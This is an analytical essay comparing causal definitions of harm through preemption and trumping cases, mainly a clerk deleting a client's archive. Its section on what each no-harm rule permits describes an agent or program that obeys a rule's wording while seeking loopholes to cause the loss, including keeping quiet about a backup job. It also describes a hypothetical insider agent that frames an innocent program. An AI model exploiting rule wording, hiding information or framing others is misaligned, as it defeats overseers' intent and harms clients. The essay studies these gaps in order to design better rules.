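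Using a default utility also avoids Johansson and Risberg's objection that almost every act becomes harmful if we compare it with the best thing the agent could have done. Under H1, you don't harm a stranger by keeping what you own, as long as the stranger's utility is no lower than the default.

Holding facts fixed makes harm harder to compute. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an act did harm is intractable in general, and the time it takes probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. The simple but-for test, which holds nothing fixed, is quite feasible to compute. Beckers and colleagues expect most models of harm to be small enough that the computing time won't matter. Richens and colleagues reply that the definition can't be applied even to their own drug-dose model, which has a continuous range of doses.

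### The archive under both definitions

Neither group discusses the archive or any case of trumping, so the verdicts in this part are derived from their definitions. The client's utility is 0 with the archive and −100 without it, the clerk's default action is to leave the archive alone, and the default utility is 0.

In early and late preemption, Richens and colleagues' basic definition gives the harm the clerk causes as 0, because the job would have destroyed the archive without her command. If we leave out the arrow that stops the job, the archive survives without her command, and the harm is 100. Beckers and colleagues' definition also gives 100, because it lets us hold fixed that the job did not delete the files.

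For trumping, let L be 1 if the archive is lost. With two-valued variables X for the clerk's command and Y for the job's, and nothing else, the equation is the one for a tie:

L = X or Y

Now there is no arrow from the clerk's command to the job's, so there is nothing useful to leave out, and the harm is 0 on both versions of Richens and colleagues' definition. The clerk's command does not harm the client on Beckers and colleagues' definition either, because removing it leaves the job's command in force, and holding Y at 1 changes nothing. But the two commands together meet H1 and H2 and do 100 units of harm. As in plural harm, the higher-ranking command and the one it overrode have the same status.

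Now add a variable B for the job's command taking effect:

B = Y and not X

L = X or B

With B held at 0, the archive would survive without the clerk's command. She therefore does 100 units of harm under both Beckers and colleagues' definition and the path-specific one, while the job's command does none under either. This matches Schaffer's judgment about the major and the sergeant.

We could instead record the same information with one variable, T, for which command takes effect. T can be "clerk's", "job's" or "neither", and the archive is lost unless T is "neither". If we take away the clerk's command, the archive is lost whether we let T change to "job's" or hold it at "clerk's". The clerk's command alone now does no harm under any of the definitions, and the two commands together are again to blame. B and T both describe a system that obeys the higher rank, but B lets us suppose that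 the job's command had no effect without also supposing that the clerk's did.

| Model | Richens and colleagues, total harm | Richens and colleagues, direct harm | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early preemption | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Late preemption | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trumping, commands only | 0 | 0 | 0 for the clerk alone, 100 for both commands |
| Trumping, with B added | 0 | 100 | 100 |
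| Trumping, with T added | 0 | 0 | 0 for the clerk alone, 100 for both commands |

Beckers and colleagues' definition can also give the wrong answer about the clerk who only moves the job to another server. If the model has a separate variable for each server, Halpern's definition counts her as a cause of the loss, so on Beckers and colleagues' definition she did 100 units of harm. H3 doesn't help, because the alternative would have been equally bad, not worse. A user of the path-specific definition can reach the same wrong answer by leaving out the arrow to the old server, or avoid it by keeping the arrow.

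Richens and colleagues raise a similar objection using the example of a drowning soldier. His officer decides not to swim out to him, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, that sniper would have held his fire, but another would have shot the soldier instead. If we hold fixed that the second sniper does not shoot and suppose that the officer attempts the rescue, the soldier lives. So by H1 and H2 the officer harmed him, although no rescue could have worked. Counting only total harm gives the better answer here. By that same measure, the clerk who deleted the archive also did no harm.

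### How much harm does each treatment do?

The two groups disagree about the treatments as well, and part of the disagreement is about preemption. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients. Half of these would have died of the disease, so Richens and colleagues' basic definition leaves them out and puts the expected harm at 10%. Beckers and colleagues count all 20%, because in every one of these deaths the treatment got there before the disease. (The path-specific definition could count them too, if we added a variable for death from the disease and held it fixed.)

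The figures for treatment 1, 0% and 16%, differ for reasons unrelated to preemption. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment. They arrive at 16% because 20% of patients die after treatment 1, and four in five of those would have lived if they had taken treatment 2. They also set the default utility at being cured. They object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody.

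Richens and colleagues had already answered that we don't normally talk about medicines in this way. If a drug does a patient no good and another would have cured her, we say the first drug was less effective, not that it harmed her. They seem to be right about the drug. Beckers and colleagues have the better argument about a doctor who withholds an effective treatment, but Richens and colleagues can account for this case by making the standard treatment the default.

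### Choosing the variables and the defaults

Both definitions need someone to choose a default, and neither paper gives a general method for doing so. Both papers use the example of a person who decides not to give someone else a set of golf clubs. Normally this is a failure to benefit, not a harm, so the default is no clubs. If the person is a shop assistant and the customer has already paid, the default is that the customer gets the clubs. Likewise, Beckers and colleagues say that not tipping a waiter harms him in the United States, where he can expect a tip, but not in much of Europe.

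Each kind of default has its own difficulties. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug, to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor counts as having done no harm, which is plainly the wrong verdict. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline and need not be the right thing to do. To find out whether the drug harmed the patient, we should compare giving it with giving no drug.

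Default utilities are harder to adjust, because the same default applies to every agent in an example. In a counterexample from Richens and colleagues, Alice decides not to give Bob her golf club. Eve then robs him, which she would not have dared to do if he had had the club. For Eve to count as harming Bob, the default must be higher than the utility of being robbed. But then Alice also counts as harming him, since he would not have fallen below the default if she had given him the club. In another example, Alice steals money from Bob, who has $1, and Eve takes pity on him and makes up the loss. Bob ends up at the obvious default of $1, so under H1 the theft did not harm him. The path-specific definition avoids both results because it gives each person's act its own default.

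The list of available acts matters as much as the default. The main example in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* is a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in eight seconds. Its rules give the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, which is too long, so the car swerves into a safety fence and injures him. Suppose the outcome is worth 1 to Bob if he is uninjured, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car, and the default is 1. In the manufacturer's model, the car can only swerve or do nothing. If the car had not swerved, and we hold fixed that it did not hit the other car, Bob would be unhurt. So the car harmed him, but it did not strictly harm him, because if it had done nothing it would in fact have hit the other car, an outcome worth 0.

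Bob says that he would have steered round the obstacle if the car had alerted him. Adding the alert as a third option changes the verdict to strict harm, because the alert would have left him with a utility of 1. Bob and the manufacturer now disagree about whether the third option belongs in the model, which depends on how well Bob drives and whether the car could have warned him.

Beckers and colleagues don't expect everyone to agree on one correct model, but they argue that a debate about harm "cannot even be had" until the parties make the causal structure explicit. This only partly answers the charge that modellers can choose their verdicts. It works well in the car case, because the value that the manufacturer and Bob dispute represents what the car could have done, and an engineer could test that. It works less well for B and T, because two people who use them may agree about everything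 the archive system does and still disagree about whether the clerk harmed the client.

Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues let the modeller pick paths without any principle. Richens and colleagues answer that researchers who measure the effect of a treatment also have to choose a baseline and decide which paths to count. That is true, but those researchers usually start with a particular effect they want to measure, whereas someone who asks whether the clerk harmed the client hopes the definition will settle the question.

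### Extensions and criticisms since 2022

Most of the later technical work uses the simpler comparison, without paths or facts held fixed. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies systems that help a human expert classify something, and aims to keep average harm below a limit the user chooses. On this measure, a system can do harm only if the expert would have been right without it, so the harm is 0 if it leads a doctor into a mistake she would have made anyway.

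Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to agents that learn to make a series of decisions. They penalize the *harm rate*, the proportion of people for whom an action turns out worse than a reference action would have. In their example, four patients each face two choices between surgery and medication. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, with an average harm rate of one half. Switching to medication the second time lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to one quarter. The penalty depends only on how the two actions compare, so it disappears if a backup would have done the same damage under the reference action.

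These methods also need to know how closely the outcomes of two treatments are correlated, which no experiment can measure. If a patient has surgery, we never see what would have happened had they taken medication instead. Li and colleagues therefore have to assume a correlation, and they recommend trying a range of assumptions to see whether the conclusions change.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to the causal model inside an AI system. If that model left out the scheduled job, the system would expect deleting the archive to leave the client 100 units worse off, but if the model included the job, it would expect the deletion to make no difference. The paper gives formulas for both causal and counterfactual harm. Its formula for causal harm starts from a baseline decision that led to a harmless outcome, but in the archive example the baseline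 leads to the loss.

A more basic criticism comes from Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*. They compare three ways of managing latent tuberculosis, with invented figures. The outcomes run from 1, death, to 6, a cure without side effects:

| Treatment | Outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 for one sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
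| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on none, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched whenever the new treatment helped at least as many patients as it harmed would move from none to strong to weak, and end up with a treatment more harmful than none. Sawant and Stensrud would instead define harm by expected utility, which is equal for all three treatments here.

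The circle depends on counting the people harmed while ignoring how badly each is harmed, and on changing the baseline at each step. Richens and colleagues' harm-averse agent avoids it as long as the default stays the same, because each treatment then gets a single score. Sawant and Stensrud's replacement definition would also fail to handle preemption. The client's expected utility is −100 whether or not the clerk enters her command, so on their definition the clerk does no harm in any of the three patterns.

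Beckers and colleagues define harm using Halpern's account of causation, but they say that most of their argument would hold under a different account. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) offers one alternative, again with Suzy and Billy as the main example. It equates causation with counterfactual dependence in a simplified model that in effect ignores the backup process. Anyone who used it to define harm would still need to decide which simplifications to allow.

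## What each repaired no-harm rule still permits

Suppose the clerk wants the archive gone. Her employer has forbidden her to cause the client a loss, and she follows the wording of that rule but doesn't care about its purpose. She knows that a colleague has scheduled a job to delete the archive at midnight. The rule's definition of causing determines which deletions she may carry out. The same is true for a program that does her work and searches for any permitted way to get rid of the archive.

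### Six rules and three deletions

Each of the rules below forbids her to enter a command that causes the loss. Her command counts as a cause under each rule if:

1. **But-for:** the loss would not have occurred without her command.
2. **Chain:** a chain of events leads from her command to the loss, and each event depends on the one before.
3. **Exact time:** without her command, the loss would not have occurred at the same time and in the same manner.
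4. **Hold-fixed:** the loss would not have occurred without her command, given that the job did not delete the files.
5. **Influence:** a range of small changes to her command would have changed when or how the loss occurred.
6. **Removal:** if nobody had scheduled the job, the loss would not have occurred without her command.

Both commands run the same deletion program, so the files are always lost in the same way. In the trumping version, both commands stay in force until the files are gone, and the model records only whether each command was given. The verdicts in the table are derived from the six definitions. The philosophers and computer scientists who proposed those definitions did not apply them to the archive.

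| Rule | Early: her 17:00 command cancels the job | Late: her command runs at 23:59 | Trumping: both commands arrive at midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Permitted. The job would have deleted the files at midnight. | Permitted. The job would have deleted them a minute later. | Permitted. The system would have obeyed the job's command. |
| Chain | Forbidden. At 20:00 the loss depends on her waiting command. | Permitted. The job can delete the files until they are gone. | Permitted. The job's command is in force throughout. |
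| Exact time | Permitted. The files vanish at midnight either way. | Forbidden. Without her command they vanish a minute later. | Permitted. The files vanish at midnight either way. |
| Hold-fixed | Forbidden. If the job deletes nothing, the files need her command to vanish. | Forbidden. The job found no files, and we can hold that fixed. | Permitted. The job's command did arrive, so there is no failure to hold fixed. |
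| Influence, if her command could have varied | Forbidden. An order to delete half would have cost the client half. | Forbidden. Running it at 23:58 would have moved the loss to 23:58. | Forbidden. An order to delete half would have overridden the job. |
| Influence, if her command is a bare switch | Permitted. The loss is the same with the switch on or off. | Permitted. The only alternative is "off", which is not a range. | Permitted. The loss is the same with the switch on or off. |
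| Removal | Forbidden. With no job, only her command threatens the files. | Forbidden, for the same reason. | Forbidden, for the same reason. |

The chain rule permits trumping only because both commands stay in force. If the system discarded the job's command first, the rule would forbid her deletion. Whether she broke the rule can therefore depend on a software detail she has never seen.

The hold-fixed rule forbids trumping if we add a variable for whether the job's command took effect. We could instead extend the rule to anyone whose act is *part of* a cause. The two commands together caused the loss, so the clerk would be in breach, but so would the colleague whose command the system ignored.

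The influence rule needs more care because Lewis requires a range of alterations to the cause, not just one. In the late version, if the clerk had ordered only half the archive deleted, the job would still have deleted the other half at midnight. The clerk's command has influence because altering it could have made the files vanish in two stages or at another time. A switch that always deletes the whole archive at 23:59 allows neither variation. Leaving it off would have delayed the loss by a minute, so if one alternative counts as a range, the rule still forbids the late deletion. If a real range is required, the rule permits using the switch even when there is no midnight job, so it needs the but-for rule beside it.

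The clerk could also make an ordinary command behave like a bare switch by installing a program that rewrites every deletion order as a full deletion at midnight. No change to her wording or timing would then matter. This resembles the stories named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which someone is ready to correct an agent who deviates but never has to. Jovanovic (2025), in *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation*, uses such stories against Lewis's influence theory. Schaffer argued against the theory in 2001 that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation, though Noordhof, in *In defence of influence?*, finds important parts of Schaffer's argument defective.

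### Switching to a permitted deletion

Under the chain rule, the clerk may not enter the 17:00 command, but she may leave the job on the schedule and run her own command at 23:59. The client then loses the same 100 units plus a minute's use of the archive, so the rule permits a deletion that is slightly worse for the client than the one it forbids.

The exact-time rule forbids the 23:59 deletion, but she can still cancel the job at 17:00 and set her own command for midnight. Or she can send the command at midnight and rely on her rank. The chain rule also permits this second method.

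This works only while the job is in place. If the colleague noticed his mistake and cancelled the job at 21:00, the loss would depend on a clerk who had planned to act at 23:59, and the chain rule would forbid her to act. The rule therefore gives her a reason to keep the job in place, and so to avoid telling the client about it or asking the colleague whether he meant to schedule it. We could extend the rule to omissions so that her silence also counts as a cause, but it would then cover a great many other people who failed to do something.

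The but-for rule permits two people to cause a loss if each expects the other to cause it anyway. Suppose two clerks of equal rank both follow the rule and both want an archive deleted, though neither has been given that job. If each expects the other to order the deletion at midnight, the rule permits each to order it too, because the archive would be lost without her order. If each expects the other to hold back, the rule forbids both orders.

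Automated decisions can have the same gap. In an example from *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), a system refuses Alice a loan because of her gender and therefore never checks her credit, which would also have led to a refusal. Changing only her gender leaves the refusal in place, so an auditor using the but-for test would conclude that her gender was not a cause. Holding fixed that no credit check took place correctly identifies her gender as a cause. A lender could use the but-for test to defend such a system whenever it refused a woman with poor credit.

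Alice's loan and the clerk's switches are invented examples of what the rules permit. They are not evidence that any deployed system has looked for a gap in these rules and used it.

### Removing the backup as well as the act

Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, work out a version of the removal rule, which they call a modified but-for test. They represent a history as a list of actions, one after another, and proceed as follows:

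1. Identify the *primary cause* by a separate definition. For an effect that happens at once, this is the action that made the effect true, provided that no later action made it false again.
2. Replace that action with one that does nothing.
3. See whether some other action is now the primary cause. If so, the original cause had preempted it, so replace that action too.
4. Repeat until no primary cause is left.

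Khan and colleagues call the result a "defused" situation. They prove that the effect does not occur in it unless either the altered list of actions has become impossible to carry out or a condition that could produce the effect already held at the start.

In the late version of the archive example, the clerk's 23:59 command is the primary cause. When we replace it, the job's midnight run becomes the primary cause, and when we replace that too, the archive survives. The colleague escapes blame because step 1 had already identified the clerk.

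The procedure also covers effects that build up over time. In Khan and colleagues' example, a reactor core starts at −50 degrees. A ruptured pipe heats it by 35 degrees a second, and a rupture combined with a failed cooling system heats it by 100. The pipe ruptures at second 5, the cooling fails at second 15, and somebody repairs the pipe at second 26. The core passes 1,000 degrees at second 22. The cooling failure is the primary cause because it set the heating rate at that moment. Without it, the core would have reached only 685 degrees by the time of the repair, so the procedure needs only one replacement.

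If we move the repair to second 40, the case becomes one of preemption, because without the cooling failure, the rupture alone would have brought the core to 1,000 degrees at second 35. The plain but-for test now fails, and the procedure has to remove the rupture too, although it happened before the primary cause. The early version of the archive example can work the same way. The colleague schedules the job in the morning and the clerk's command displaces it at 17:00, so without her command, his job would run.

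Passing this test does not show that step 1 found the right cause. Khan and colleagues point out that the effect would also disappear if we defined the cause as the last real action on the list, because the procedure would then remove the actions one by one from the end. So the test can only support a verdict that we reached in some other way. It also assumes that no two actions happen at the same time. In the trumping version, we would have to list one of the midnight commands before the other, and the verdict would depend on which we listed first.

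Without step 1, the removal rule treats the clerk and the colleague alike. The loss depends on her command if we assume there was no job, and on the job if we assume she gave no command. This is true in all three versions, so the rule counts him as causing the loss in each.

We can try to restrict what may be removed by using the second test in the earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) applies that test to an assassin who poisons a drink while a backup stands ready to do the same, and the backup does not count as a cause. But this result depends on the backup having done nothing to the drink, and a trumped command has no such missing step unless we add one to the model.

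*Actual Causation in CP-logic* (2011) uses timing instead. It ignores whatever happened after the effect and then tests for dependence. In the late version, the job ran after the loss, so we drop the job and find that the clerk caused the loss. Nobody has to identify the cause beforehand. But in the early version the job never ran, so that case needs a further rule, and timing doesn't help when both commands arrive at midnight.

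A gentler method ignores the backup without supposing that it failed. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* does this for Suzy and Billy by deleting the arrow from Billy's hit to the bottle. The equation for the bottle then implies that the bottle shatters if Suzy's rock hits, and may or may not shatter otherwise. Without her throw, the bottle *might* have stayed whole, which is enough to make her a cause.

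This method doesn't count Billy as causing the harm, because we may delete an arrow only if no other route connects the same two variables. If we deleted the arrow from Suzy's hit to the bottle, her hit would still affect the bottle by keeping Billy's rock from hitting it. In the two-valued model of trumping, neither command affects the other, so we can't tell the commands apart this way.

### Rules that forbid harmless acts

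An employer who wanted to stop the clerk at any cost could use the removal rule and accept that it accuses the colleague as well. The other rules also forbid acts that did no harm:

| Rule | Harmful deletions it permits | A harmless act it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | All three | Failing to prevent a loss, if the rule covers omissions |
| Chain | Late and trumping | Moving the scheduled job to another server |
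| Exact time | Early and trumping | Trying to cancel a deletion and only delaying it |
| Hold-fixed | Trumping, in the two-valued model | Moving the job, if the model has a variable for each server |
| Influence | All three, with a bare switch | Trying to cancel a deletion and only delaying it |
| Removal | None | Scheduling a job that deletes nothing, unless we already know the cause |

The but-for rule counts too many omissions as causes. Andreas and Günther give the example of a houseplant that dies because nobody waters it. It would have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, so the rule counts her failure to water it as a cause of its death, along with everybody else's. The usual remedy is to appeal to what is normal, which excludes the Queen's failure but still counts that of a neighbour who promised to water the plant.

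If we rule out situations that break the model's equations, the clerk who only moves the job no longer counts as causing harm, but in cases of preemption the backup can count as part of the cause. Suzy's throw is then no longer a cause by itself. Andreas and Günther point out that Billy's throw becomes part of the cause, along with Suzy's, because we have to remove both to save the window. In the same way, the colleague whose job deleted nothing now counts as having helped cause the harm.

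Under Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition, amended in the same way, Billy still doesn't count as a cause of the harm. But the definition gives the wrong result for the hiker if the model includes a second boulder that never fell. We can then suppose, without violating any of the model's equations, that the second boulder fell instead of the first, so the first boulder again counts as a cause of her safety.

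Gallow's theory uses normality differently: it counts only abnormal events as causes. Andreas and Günther reply with the example of a driver who normally crosses a mountain range by tunnel. When the tunnel closes, she takes the pass instead. Gallow's theory implies that the closure caused her to cross the mountains, which she would have done anyway. If moving jobs between servers is unusual at the clerk's firm, the theory would treat the clerk who moved one the same way.

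Whether it is a mistake to accuse the colleague depends on how we use the rule. It makes sense to forbid him in advance to schedule the deletion, since he can't rely on somebody else deleting the files first. But if we use the same rule the next morning to decide who must pay, we blame him for a deletion that his job didn't carry out.

A broad rule can even forbid every option an agent has. In the self-driving car example, swerving into the fence harmed Bob but did not *strictly* harm him, because hitting the stationary car would have been worse. Beckers and colleagues note that in every case of this kind, the alternative would have been a strict harm. If doing nothing counts as an option, a rule against all harm forbids both of the car's options, while a rule against only strict harm allows it to swerve.

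The clerk can exploit that milder rule. At 17:00 she cancels the job and orders the deletion of everything except one file worth 1 unit. The client loses 99 units instead of 100, so she has not strictly harmed the client compared with doing nothing. The rule forbids what she did only if the model includes a third option, cancelling the job and deleting nothing.

### Combining the chain rule and the exact-time rule

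The chain rule forbids the early deletion and the exact-time rule forbids the late one, so an employer might forbid any deletion that breaks either rule. This would still permit trumping and one kind of late preemption, because neither rule forbids them.

Suppose the system keeps a queue of deletion orders and starts the first one at midnight. The clerk places her order ahead of the job's. Her order deletes the files, and the job's order runs a second later and finds nothing to delete. Without her order, the job's would have run first and deleted the files at midnight, so the exact-time rule permits what she did. The chain rule also permits it, because the job would still delete the files if her order disappeared from the queue at 20:00 or failed as it started.

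We can close this gap by using both ideas in a single chain that ends with the loss *at exactly midnight*:

1. If she had not entered her order, it would not have started at midnight.
2. If it had failed just after starting, the job would have deleted the files a second later, so the loss at exactly midnight would not have occurred.

Both links hold, so the clerk has broken the combined rule. The rule still permits harm in trumping cases, because at every stage before the deletion, the job's command would have produced the same loss at the same moment if her command had failed.

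The combination also leads to the false accusations of both rules. An employer who forbids whatever either rule forbids will discipline both the clerk who moved the job and the technician who tried to cancel the deletion. The single chain covers even more acts, since it can begin with anything that shifted one of its stages by a second, such as a colleague printing a long report on the same server.

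### Accepting missed causes to avoid false ones

Du and Chen (2026) openly choose which error to risk in *Audita*, their proposed audit system for groups of AI programs and robots. Every command carries its author's signature. Before any counterfactual test, Audita discards commands whose intended effects never reached the harm, so the owner of a preempted command gets a responsibility of 0. It then applies Halpern's modified definition to the remaining commands. If two commands were each sufficient for the harm, each gets a responsibility of one half.

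Audita reports a cause only if replaying the events without it makes the harm sufficiently less likely. Du and Chen accept that this rule will sometimes miss a cause, which they prefer to accusing somebody falsely. To handle trumping, Audita would still need a record of whether the job's command took effect.

An agent can also arrange for someone else to be a cause. In a proof, Du and Chen describe a hypothetical insider that sends a harmful command whenever an innocent program's message is present, and otherwise behaves well. The harm would not have happened without the innocent message, so its sender counts as a but-for cause and gets a responsibility of 1. To protect the innocent program, Audita treats an agent as culpable only if it both caused the harm and broke a duty registered in advance.

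That second requirement works well if the duty is specific. A clerk with a duty not to delete client archives breaks it in all three versions, whatever the job would have done. If her only duty is to cause no loss, we must again choose one of the six tests to decide whether she broke it.
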